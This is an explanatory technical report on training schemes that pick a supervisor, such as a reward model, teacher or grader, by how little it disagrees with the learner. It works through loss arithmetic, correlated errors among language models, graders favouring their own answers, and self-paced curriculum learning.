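# Choosing supervisors by how little they disagree with the learner

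## What does it mean to choose a supervisor by how little it disagrees with the learner?

In machine learning, the model being trained is called the learner. It learns to match a signal from a supervisor, which can be a person who labels photographs, an answer key or, increasingly, another model. The loss measures how far the learner's output is from that signal. It is near zero when the two already match and grows as they differ more. After each batch of examples, the training program makes an update, which moves the learner's internal parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

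Language models can have several kinds of supervisor. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the classic three-step recipe, which starts with a model that can already follow instructions. People compare pairs of its answers and mark the better one, which produces preference pairs (a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one). A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the language model trains on its scores instead of new human judgments. In this setting, the learner is usually called the policy. A grader also judges answers, but against a stated standard, such as a checklist of what a good medical answer must contain. In distillation, the supervisor is a teacher model, and the learner, now called the student, imitates its text or word-by-word predictions.

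Developers often have more than one supervisor available. Several recent models finish their training with a group of specialist teachers. Lambert counts nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten each for DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra. Reward models also differ in their strengths and weaknesses. Wu and Lu (2025) point out in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* that the model ranked first overall on the RewardBench 2 benchmark scores lower than the second-ranked model on factual accuracy. Scoring every answer with every reward model multiplies the compute needed, and the scores can conflict. Some training schemes therefore add a selector, a rule or algorithm that chooses which supervisor, or which piece of supervision, the learner gets next.

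A selector can simply choose a supervisor by subject. According to *MOPD-Router* (2026), the standard practice with specialist teachers is to send mathematics prompts to the mathematics teacher and code prompts to the code teacher. This requires subject labels and assumes that the specialist is the best guide throughout. Ideally, the selector would pick the supervisor that is most often right on the examples at hand, but identifying that supervisor requires trusted answers, and a live training run has few of them. Wu and Lu note that nobody can collect human verdicts in real time on the answers a policy generates, so there is no direct check that the chosen reward model labelled them correctly. The learner's own loss, by contrast, is available at every step and takes almost no extra computation. This explains the pattern this report examines, in which a selector chooses among several supervisors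 using a score based on the learner's own loss or confidence.

A pupil learning French is a rough analogy. Four tutors are willing to mark her exercises, but she can afford only one at a time. Before handing in each exercise, she writes down the corrections she expects. Afterwards she counts the surprises, and the next week she returns to whichever tutor surprised her least. That tutor may be good, if her French is also good. He may correct one small point at a time, so that each correction is easy to take in. Or he may share her mistaken belief that "je suis vingt ans" means "I am twenty" (the French say "j'ai vingt ans") and pass the sentence every time. Her count of surprises can be the same in all three cases.

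### What the selector picks

Published schemes differ in how large a piece of supervision the selector handles.

- A single label: volunteers tag a million photographs, some of them wrongly, and the training program keeps only the tags that the learner currently fits best.
- An example: self-paced learning starts with the examples on which the learner's loss is lowest and admits harder ones later.
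- One of several answers: Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, gather answers to each instruction from several models and train the student on whichever answer it already finds most probable, a method they call GRAPE.
- A teacher: *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) ranks candidate teachers by how likely their answers look to the student before any training, since training a student on each candidate in turn is expensive.
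- A reward model: Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *LASeR*, let a bandit algorithm (a method that tries out several options and gradually favours the one that has paid best) pick one reward model for each batch of prompts.
- A grader: *Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes a choice among five candidate graders for medical answers.

The grader case is an exception to the pattern. The selection compared each candidate's judgments of 40 answers from the policy with reference judgments, and did not use the policy's loss. The chosen grader's correlation with the reference judgments averaged 0.71 over five types of judgment. A selector that minimized disagreement with the policy would have ignored the reference judgments and chosen the grader whose verdicts the policy could best predict.

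### Which number the selector uses

The score can come from different moments in training, and the moment changes its meaning.

The learner's loss on a supervisor's text before the update measures how closely the two already agree. Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2025) use this loss as one of the baselines in *In Good GRACEs*, a study of teacher selection. They compute the untrained student's loss on each teacher's text and test how well it predicts the student's later accuracy.

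The learner's loss after an update depends on both how much it already agreed with the supervisor and how readily it moved toward the supervisor's labels. LASeR uses this post-update loss. It trains the policy on a batch labelled by the chosen reward model, then gives the bandit algorithm the negative of the training loss as the reward for that choice.

The drop in loss measures only how far the learner has moved. *RL-Guided Data Selection for Language Model Finetuning* (2025) scores a cluster of training data by how much adding it to the training set changes a small stand-in model's loss on validation data. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) describes a related scheme for teachers, D³-MOPD, which gives time to each subject according to how far the student still is from that subject's teacher and how much progress it has made recently. A rule of this sort can favour a supervisor who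 disagrees with the learner, because a loss already close to zero can hardly fall further.

Surprisal is the same idea applied to text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the learner gives to a passage, usually averaged over its tokens (words or pieces of words). Raising e to that average gives the perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means the learner was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) scores teachers partly by surprisal, using a sample of 200 worked solutions per candidate.

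Confidence can be measured without outside labels. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop in which a model's reward for an answer is the log-probability it assigns to that answer, so the learner and supervisor are the same model. Some schemes instead use the teacher's confidence, which is a different quantity. In *Compatibility Matters*, Wei, Woo and colleagues (2026) compare two rules for choosing a teacher at each token. One picks the teacher whose predictions are most concentrated, regardless of the student, and the other picks the teacher closest to the student. They note that the confidence rule is a better guide to success when the teacher is "correctly confident", but the confidence score does not show whether that condition holds.

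None of these numbers determines whether the selector should prefer low or high disagreement. *Every Token Needs Its Own Teacher* (2026) first keeps the teachers that agree with the majority, then picks the one furthest from the student.

### Why a low loss means a small lesson

Suppose the supervisor answers a yes/no question, and the learner gives probability p to the supervisor's answer. The standard loss is the log loss, L = −ln p. The learner computes p from a raw score z, the logit, as p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The gradient of the loss with respect to the logit measures how strongly the example pushes the logit. The loss changes with p at the rate −1/p, and p changes with z at the rate p(1 − p), so the gradient is −(1 − p). The push therefore has size 1 − p, and since p = e^(−L), the loss alone determines it as 1 − e^(−L).

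| Loss | Probability the learner gave to the supervisor's answer | Size of the gradient on the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2.3 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

An example with a loss of 2.3 pushes about eighteen times as hard as one with a loss of 0.05. The push nearly equals the loss when the loss is small but levels off below 1 as the loss grows, so doubling the loss from 2.3 to 4.6 raises the push only from 0.90 to 0.99.

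Preference training follows the same arithmetic. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a widely used method that trains a policy on preference pairs with a log loss. An answer's implicit reward is a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under a frozen reference copy. The probability p is then the logistic function (the formula that turned z into p above) of the preferred answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's. The gradient weights each pair by 1 − p, which the paper annotates as "higher weight when reward estimate is wrong". Without this weight, training could make the language model degenerate. When the policy starts out identical to its reference copy, every pair begins at p = 0.5 and a loss of 0.69, whichever answer the supervisor prefers.

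For text, the formula applies to each token separately. The logit of the token the teacher wrote gets a push of 1 − p, where p is the probability the student gave that token. Other things being equal, a selector that picks the supervisor with the lowest loss before the update therefore picks the one that would change the learner least.

The push on the logit is only one factor in the update, which also depends on how the logit responds to the model's parameters. Panigrahi and colleagues observe that because common optimizers rescale gradients, a gradient's direction matters more than its length. Wei and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model with two teachers of equal strength, the teacher whose internal features are closer to the student's has the larger initial pull, because the student can use more of its signal. Having similar internal features is therefore different from agreeing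 on the output. It also matters when the disagreement is measured. A loss of 0.05 after the update shows only that little remains to learn from that example, and the student may already have learned a lot from it if the loss began at 2.3.

### Confirming and correcting feedback

Feedback is confirming when it endorses what the learner would have done anyway, and correcting when it disagrees with the learner where the learner is wrong. For a yes/no question on which the learner leans clearly one way, there are four possibilities.

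| | Supervisor is right | Supervisor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Learner is right | Low loss: confirms a correct answer | High loss: pushes towards an error |
| Learner is wrong | High loss: corrects an error | Low loss: confirms an error |

The loss separates agreement from disagreement, which are the two diagonals of the table, but a developer wants a selector that separates the columns. The formula −ln p has no term for the truth, so a tutor who crosses out a correct "j'ai vingt ans" can produce the same loss of 2.3 as one who crosses out a mistaken "je suis vingt ans".

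Feedback that confirms a learner's answer can be useful. A learner that gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.51 on it and still receives a push of 0.4. Repeated pushes can turn an answer it gives some of the time into one it gives reliably. But they strengthen a wrong answer just as effectively when the supervisor confirms it.

High loss is no better as a guide to quality, and it is harder to interpret in longer texts, because a passage can surprise the student by its style alone. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) measures this for web-browsing agents whose teacher rewrites their steps. Its "perplexity premium" is the extra surprisal per token of the teacher's version over the student's own text at the same point. On the teacher's raw edits, the loss was largest on the tokens most foreign to the student, mostly where the teacher explained its reasons. The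 teacher's style was mixed with its content and reasoning there, so a high total loss doesn't show how much came from style and how much from substance.

*Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared summaries of court opinions from three sources. Across four sizes of student, summaries by the model Qwen3-14B had median perplexities between 9.7 and 19.3, and summaries by human experts between 34.1 and 76.5. The experts' summaries were by far the least familiar to the students and also the least effective training material of the three. The unfamiliarity therefore hurt these students, whatever its cause, though it is hardly evidence that the experts were wrong.

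Panigrahi and colleagues measured the size of the student's gradients on text from different teachers. They found that large gradients, which indicate disagreement, could mean either that a capable teacher was hard for the student to learn from or that the teacher had nothing to teach. Gemma-2 Instruct models solve the test problems in mathematics well, but the student's gradients on their solutions were large, and students trained on those solutions did comparatively poorly. The gradients were largest when the untrained student was used as its own teacher. Its answers were close to random, and a student trained on them reached an accuracy of 4%.

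## When is agreement with the learner a sign that a supervisor is right?

A low loss shows that the supervisor agrees with the learner. Whether this agreement is evidence that the supervisor is accurate depends on how often the learner is right and whether the two make the same mistakes.

### Independent errors

Suppose the learner answers yes/no questions correctly with probability q and the supervisor with probability r. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the supervisor is no more likely to slip on the questions the learner gets wrong than on any others. Both are right with probability qr. Both are wrong with probability (1 − q)(1 − r), and then they also agree, since a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. The total is

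P(agree) = qr + (1 − q)(1 − r) = (1 − q) + r(2q − 1).

For a learner with accuracy q, agreement changes with the supervisor's accuracy r at the rate 2q − 1, so it rises with r only if q is above 1/2.

| Learner's accuracy | Agreement with a supervisor who is right 60% of the time | Agreement with a supervisor who is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 54% | 66% |
| 0.4 | 48% | 42% |

The learner that is right 70% of the time agrees more often with the better supervisor, but the learner that is right 40% of the time agrees more often with the worse one. For the second learner, a selector that maximizes agreement would choose the worse supervisor.

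The relevant q is the learner's accuracy on the questions for which the selector is choosing a supervisor. A learner that gets 70 of 100 questions right might get 80% of the 75 easy ones right and 40% of the 25 hard ones. The learner most needs correcting on the hard questions, but if the selector chooses a supervisor separately for them, it picks the worse one.

The condition is easier to meet when there are more possible answers. If there are K answers and errors are spread evenly over the K − 1 wrong ones, two wrong answers match with probability 1/(K − 1), and the agreement rate is qr + (1 − q)(1 − r)/(K − 1). This rises with r whenever q is above 1/K. On four-option questions, the learner with 40% accuracy agrees with the weaker supervisor 32% of the time and with the stronger one 38% of the time, so agreement again ranks the two supervisors correctly.

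Language models do not spread their errors evenly across the wrong options, though. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. If s is the probability that two wrong answers coincide, agreement rises with r only when q is above s/(1 + s). For four-option questions, this threshold is 0.375 at s = 0.6, compared with 0.25 if errors were spread evenly.

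Agreement with a learner just above the threshold is also a weak signal of which supervisor is more accurate. At q = 0.55 on yes/no questions, the supervisors with 60% and 90% accuracy differ in agreement with the learner by only 3 percentage points. If all errors are independent, the selector needs roughly 1,900 questions before the gap is twice its standard error, compared with about 110 at q = 0.7.

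If the learner and several supervisors make errors independently, their rates of agreement are enough to calculate their accuracies without any trusted answers. The formula above implies that a pair's rate of agreement minus its rate of disagreement equals (2q − 1)(2r − 1). A learner and two supervisors form three pairs, so there are three products from which to calculate three unknown accuracies. With accuracies of 0.7 for the learner and 0.6 and 0.9 for the supervisors, the products are 0.08 and 0.32 for the learner's two pairs and 0.16 for the supervisors' pair. Then (2q − 1)² = 0.08 × 0.32 / 0.16 = 0.16, so 2q − 1 = 0.4 and q = 0.7. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, developed efficient algorithms that use a general version of these products. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled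 Data*, combined agreement with logical constraints between categories (an item cannot belong to two categories that exclude each other) and estimated accuracies to within a few percent of the true values on four real data sets.

But 0.16 has two square roots, and −0.4 gives q = 0.3. If the learner and both supervisors swapped their right and wrong answers, each pair would agree just as often. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, proved a theorem with the same ambiguity. They considered two classification rules that each see a different part of the input, such as a phrase and the words around it, and assumed that the two parts are independent once the true category is known. If the rules largely agree on unlabelled data, both must have low error rates, except that both may have the categories permuted. With two categories, both rules may be reversed,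 and a small amount of labelled data is needed to tell whether they are.

### Shared errors

A supervisor's errors can also overlap with the learner's. Suppose a learner gets 70 of 100 yes/no questions right. Supervisor A gets 90 right, and its errors are independent of the learner's. Supervisor B gets only 75 right, and all 25 of its errors are on questions the learner also gets wrong.

| Number of questions | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
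|---|---|---|
| Both right | 63 | 70 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 25 |
| Supervisor corrects the learner's mistake | 27 | 5 |
| Supervisor contradicts the learner's right answer | 7 | 0 |
| **Total agreement** | **66** | **95** |

A selector that maximizes agreement picks B, and so does one that minimizes loss. If the learner gives a probability of 0.9 to each of its own answers, its average loss is 0.85 on A's labels and 0.22 on B's. B never contradicts a right answer, but it also accepts most of the learner's wrong ones. A learner that adopted every label would get 90 answers right under A and only 75 under B.

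Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this kind of overlap. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors (0 if they are independent), then both err with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two models can agree because they both accept the same false claim. For yes/no questions in general, a correlation of ρ between their errors adds 2ρ√(q(1 − q)r(1 − r)) to the agreement formula. A higher ρ therefore raises agreement without making the supervisor any more accurate.

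In the example, B's errors have a correlation of 0.88 with the learner's, the highest possible for those error rates. If A's errors stay independent, B ranks above A once that correlation exceeds just 0.15. If both candidates' errors are equally correlated with the learner's, A stays ahead until the correlation reaches about 0.49, although by 0.39 its lead has shrunk from 6 percentage points to about 1. The ranking is therefore most likely to be wrong when some candidates are much more closely related to the learner than others. In LASeR, Nguyen and colleagues raise a similar concern about related reward models. Human labels can also share the learner's errors if its annotators mislabel similar inputs in the same way (systematic noise) and the learner has picked up the habit.

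### Why a rational reader trusts a source that agrees

Economists have studied the same inference in people who judge news sources. Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* (2005; *Journal of Political Economy*, 2006) shows that a perfectly rational reader rates a source more highly when its reports match the reader's prior expectations. A newspaper that announces successful cold fusion, for example, loses credibility with a reader who thinks cold fusion very unlikely.

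In their model the truth is either L or R, and the reader gives R a prior probability θ. A high-quality newspaper always reports the truth. A normal one receives a signal that is right with probability π, somewhere between 1/2 and 1. If normal newspapers report honestly, then a report of R multiplies the reader's odds that the newspaper is high-quality by

θ / [θπ + (1 − θ)(1 − π)].

The numerator is the probability that a source that is always right reports R, and the denominator is the probability that a source with accuracy π reports R. Both come from the agreement formula, with the reader's belief θ in place of q. Suppose θ = 0.8, π = 0.7, and the reader starts at even odds that the newspaper is high-quality. A report of R raises her belief that it is high-quality from 50% to 56%, and a report of L lowers it from 50% to 34%. If she has no prior leaning between R and L (θ = 0.5), either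 report leaves it at 50%.

In a 1979 experiment, people rated studies of the death penalty as more convincing when the results supported their own views. Psychologists often cite this as an example of confirmation bias, but Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that it is equally consistent with rational inference about the quality of the studies.

The inference depends on the reader being well calibrated, so that she is right about 80% of the time when she is 80% sure, and on the source's mistakes being independent of her belief, given the truth. In the model, honest newspapers meet the second condition because the noise in a newspaper's signal depends only on the true state and the newspaper's quality. The condition fails if the reader formed her opinion from the same agency report that the newspaper reprinted, and she would then count the report twice by treating the newspaper's agreement as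 further evidence.

Newspapers that know their readers' opinions can slant their reports towards those opinions, so the reports are no longer independent of them. If readers never learn the truth, a normal newspaper protects its reputation by reporting R as often as a high-quality one would, which in the example is 80% of the time. Honest reporting would produce R only 62% of the time, so in the most informative equilibrium the newspaper reports R about 47% of the time when its signal points to L. If readers always learn the truth afterwards, honest reporting is the only equilibrium. A reward model has no reputation to protect, but a selector that keeps whichever supervisor agrees most with the learner can produce a similar slant by choosing supervisors that match the learner.

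Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, model a reader whose reasoning is slightly biased but who believes it is unbiased. She learns which sources to trust by comparing their reports with her own conclusions over many issues. If her reasoning is noisy enough, a small bias can lead her to trust an unreliable source that shares her ideology more than an accurate neutral one. Solving the yes/no formula for the supervisor's accuracy shows why: r = (agreement − (1 − q))/(2q − 1). When the learner is right 55% of the time (q = 0.55), each extra percentage point of agreement looks like ten extra points of accuracy, so a shared bias that adds 3 points of agreement makes a supervisor who is right 60% of the time look right 90% of the time. A small overlap in errors therefore misleads weak learners the most. In the paper's model, seeing a diverse range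 of sources does not necessarily help the reader, and it can increase disagreement between readers.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

The correlations measured among language models are on average well above 0.15, the level at which supervisor B agrees with the learner as often as A does. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer for each of 1,000 items was the majority verdict of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. If supervisor A's errors had the lowest of these correlations with the learner's and B's had the highest, A would agree with the learner on about 70 of the 100 questions and B on about 84, so the selector would still choose B.

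Agreement was some evidence of correctness in Kohli's data. When all nine models gave the same verdict, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the majority verdict over all items. But nine independent models of that accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong verdict, and these nine did so on 51 items. Kohli calculates that the nine models amount to 2.2 independent votes, using the survey statistics formula k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of models and ρ is the correlation between them.

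Copies of one model make even more similar errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) compared repeated runs of the same model on forecasting questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.68, which made ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and it reached 0.83 for a Mistral model. The learner and supervisor B have a similar relation, which also arises naturally when a model grades its own answers.

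The extreme case is a model's agreement with itself. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs that drew 50 answers per question and found that answers with larger majorities were more likely to be right, but the relationship was weak, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59 across models and tests. GPT-4.1, the most self-consistent model on a set of graduate-level science questions, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent and slightly more accurate.

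Taking the supervisor from another company helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, judge a fixed set of claims from five data sets. They read the verdicts from the models' text and from probes, simple classifiers that work on a model's internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from one family. The models' own error rates accounted for about half of the joint mistakes, which choosing more diverse models would not remove.

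Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same base architecture, share more wrong answers. But two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that an auditor should directly estimate how models' behaviour is related, because the names of the provider and the architecture are weak evidence of independence.

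More capable models also tend to be more alike in their mistakes. Kim and colleagues found this after controlling for company, architecture and size. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached the same result with a different measure. Accurate models often agree because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. It then divides the remainder by the largest possible excess, so 0 means no more agreement than independence predicts and 1 is the maximum. The measure also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Among 130 models, each compared only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, similarity rose with accuracy. If a developer replaces both learner and supervisor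 with better models, each may therefore be right more often, but their remaining errors may be harder to notice.

#### How much of the correlation is real?

The size of these correlations depends on the baseline. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that estimates of excess agreement depend on how the analyst defines independence and which models and questions the analyst chooses, and that some choices can make the excess almost disappear. One reason is that two models can both fail on a hard question without sharing a bias.

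Forecasters' errors can be correlated even if each forecaster reasons well and separately. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising event gives all three models a large error in the same direction. The correlations therefore overstate how much the models share faults of reasoning. Kohli tried to account for the difficulty of items by grouping them by how much the human annotators disagreed. With three groups, difficulty explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall from independent voting, and with ten groups it explained 13.5%.

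The cause of the correlation matters less for choosing a supervisor than for a claim about monoculture, because the agreement formula depends only on the probability that the learner and supervisor are both wrong. If they give the same wrong answers to the same hard questions, they count as agreeing, regardless of what made the questions hard.

Sometimes every candidate is wrong, and then no selector can find a correct label. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong, including one on which all 37 gave the same wrong answer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured how often 67 models all fail together. On a multiple-choice version of the science questions that Ding used, they almost never did. When the models had to write out an answer to the same questions, there were some that none of them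 got right. On open-ended tasks, estimates from pairwise correlations understated these joint failures by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3.

Checking for contradictions can catch some shared errors without trusted answers. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if two models both accept both, they share an error. When the models gave their verdicts as text, up to 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, and this check alone could guarantee that at least 11% were false. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent. A supervisor trained to be consistent can therefore pass the check and still share the learner's errors.

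### Graders that favour their own answers

A grader that answers a question wrongly will tend to accept the same wrong answer from the policy. Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers as the key for scoring other models. Each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong. Once a policy becomes more accurate than its grader, the grader will therefore mark some of the policy's improvements as mistakes.

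Goel and colleagues tested more generally whether graders favour models similar to themselves. Nine graders marked free-text answers from 39 models to difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. Models more similar to a grader tended to receive higher scores from it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation arose because better models were also more similar to the graders, but correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after controlling for each model's true accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was 10 percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

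Research on this problem began with the narrower case of models grading their own text. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defined self-preference as a model's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of people and other models. It distinguished this from self-recognition, a model's ability to identify its own outputs, because a model can favour its own text without recognising it. How often a grader picks its own answer is an imperfect measure of bias because, as *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out, a strong model's answers may really be better. Researchers have tried several ways to separate bias from quality.

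One way to tell bias from deserved preference is to use a better measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a reference score from the score a grader gives its own answer, and counts only the excess as bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses tasks with checkable answers, where a grader that prefers its own correct answer to a wrong one has made no mistake. Much of the self-preference of capable models was legitimate by this test, but harmful self-preference persisted when the grader's own answer was wrong. Stronger models gave wrong answers less often, but favoured them more strongly when they did. Having the grader reason at length before its verdict reduced the harmful self-preference.

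Another approach is to compare graders with one another. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, fitted a statistical model to 7,489 verdicts by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Graders were modestly more lenient towards models from their own family, after allowing for each grader's strictness and the quality of each model's answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared each grader's ranking of its own medical answers with outside graders' rankings of the same answers. Every grader ranked its own answers higher than the outside graders did. Removing the marking rubric did not weaken the effect, and revealing which model had written each answer reduced it by only about 8%. However, outside graders can also be wrong, and they may share errors.

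*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter baseline, because graders make more mistakes on hard questions, whoever wrote the answers. It compares how often a grader votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for a similarly wrong answer from another model of about the same ability. Only the difference counts as self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a task with no correct answer instead of generated text, where style and quality are hard to separate. With authorship hidden, self-preference disappeared, and a small effect in the opposite direction remained once they controlled for quality and strictness. Labelling a choice as the grader's own raised its score, even when the label was false.

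These results conflict more on whether graders are biased toward their own work than on what feedback a policy would receive. If a grader passes the policy's wrong answer because the question was too hard for both of them, the policy receives the same confirming feedback as it would from a biased grader. The strict baseline is the right test for bias, but it subtracts some of the errors that matter in training.

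Graders may favour their own text partly because it is familiar. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier studies that link self-preference to perplexity, which some selectors also use to choose a supervisor. To that extent, a selector and a grader that both favour familiar text would err in the same direction.

### Similar supervisors and smaller gains

Goel and colleagues also measured how similarity affects training. They used weak-to-strong training, in which a larger student learns from the labels of a smaller supervisor already trained on the task. They paired each of four supervisors with 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of three students with 7 to 9 billion, and trained each of the 12 pairs on 15 language tasks. On average, the students' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the supervisors' 79.2%.

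Before training, the researchers measured how similar the supervisor's answers were to the student's, much as an agreement-based selector would. The more similar the answers were, the less the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. Part of this reflects accuracy, because a supervisor that is much more accurate than the student is also likely to differ from it more. After controlling for the accuracy gap, the correlation was much weaker, at −0.35, but a selector favouring the most similar supervisor would still tend to pick one that improves the student less.

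Goel and colleagues trained a second copy of each student on the true answers to see where the gains came from. On test questions that this copy got wrong and the supervisor got right, the student trained by the supervisor was right 42.2% of the time. They attribute those answers to knowledge the supervisor had and the student lacked. Where the supervisor was wrong and the copy was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time, so it often kept its own knowledge despite poor labels. The study does not prove that similarity itself reduces the gain, because nobody yet has a reliable way to make a supervisor less similar to a student without making it less capable.

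## What does training on easy examples first show about selecting by loss?

Researchers were selecting by loss well before they trained language models on rewards. They first used it to order a learner's training examples. This early form had a safeguard, because it could postpone examples with high loss but had to include them before training ended.

### From a teacher's order to the learner's own

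Curriculum learning means training on easy examples first and gradually adding harder ones. *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) defines this formally. Each example has a weight between 0 and 1 that can never fall during training, and the mix of examples must become more varied. Every weight must reach 1 by the end, so the learner finishes on the full training set.

In one experiment, a neural network learned to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. It trained first on squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then switched to the full range of shapes. The latest switch tested, after 128 of at most 256 passes through the data, gave the lowest test error. A network that trained on both sets mixed together did significantly worse, so the extra examples do not explain the gain. Training on the easy shapes alone gave poor results. In another experiment, a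 language model read Wikipedia with a vocabulary of the 5,000 most common words, which grew by 5,000 with each pass until it reached 20,000. This model was slightly but significantly better at ranking the correct next word than one that used the full vocabulary from the start.

In these experiments, people who knew the task decided what was easy. In a third experiment, a simple classifier learned from 50 artificial examples, and an example counted as easy if it fell on the correct side of the best possible dividing line. Training on only the easy examples cut the error from 17.1% to 16.3%. The experimenters knew the best line because they had generated the data, but a selector using the learner's loss doesn't have that knowledge.

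Kumar, Packer and Koller (2010), in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*, replaced the teacher's ranking with the learner's loss. They argued that people often cannot rank thousands of examples, and that what a person finds easy may not be easy for the algorithm. They counted an example as easy if the learner could readily predict its label. They considered using the learner's confidence instead, but rejected this because "certainty does not imply correctness". Using the label compares the learner with an outside source, although it still relies on the label being right.

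The test problems each had a hidden part. For example, a photograph's label might say that it showed a deer but not where the deer was, so the learner had to work out the location and the animal's appearance together. A bad early guess can trap an ordinary algorithm in a poor solution. In 100 runs on DNA sequences, the ordinary algorithm ended with a test error of 50%, no better than guessing, 18 times, and the self-paced version did so once. Where the ordinary algorithm avoided such traps, the gains were small. For four of the five proteins in that experiment, the average test errors of the two methods differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. On handwritten digits, self-paced learning lowered the best test error for one of four pairs of digits, matched it for the other three, and took about three times as long.

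### How the threshold works

Self-paced learning chooses the model and a set of weights vᵢ, each between 0 and 1, to minimise

Σ vᵢLᵢ − λΣ vᵢ,

where Lᵢ is the loss on example i and λ is a threshold set by the developer. Without the second term, the learner could reach a perfect score of zero by giving every example a weight of zero. The second term rewards it by λ for each example it includes.

Training alternates between two steps:

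1. Keep the model fixed and choose the weights. The objective equals Σ vᵢ(Lᵢ − λ), so including an example lowers it only if the example's loss is below λ. The best choice is vᵢ = 1 when Lᵢ < λ and vᵢ = 0 otherwise.
2. Keep the weights fixed and train the model on the selected examples in the usual way.

The program then recalculates the losses and repeats both steps, raising λ as training proceeds. The table shows which of five examples the rule selects when λ is 0.5, 1 and 2. The table uses the same losses throughout to keep the arithmetic simple, but in real training they would change after every update.

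| Loss | Probability the learner gives to the label | Size of the gradient on the logit | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | in | in | in |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.33 | in | in | in |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.59 | out | in | in |
| 1.8 | 0.17 | 0.83 | out | out | in |
| 3.0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | out | out | out |

At λ = 0.5, the learner trains on two of the five examples, but these supply only 15% of the total push all five would give. The share rises to 36% at λ = 1 and 66% at λ = 2.

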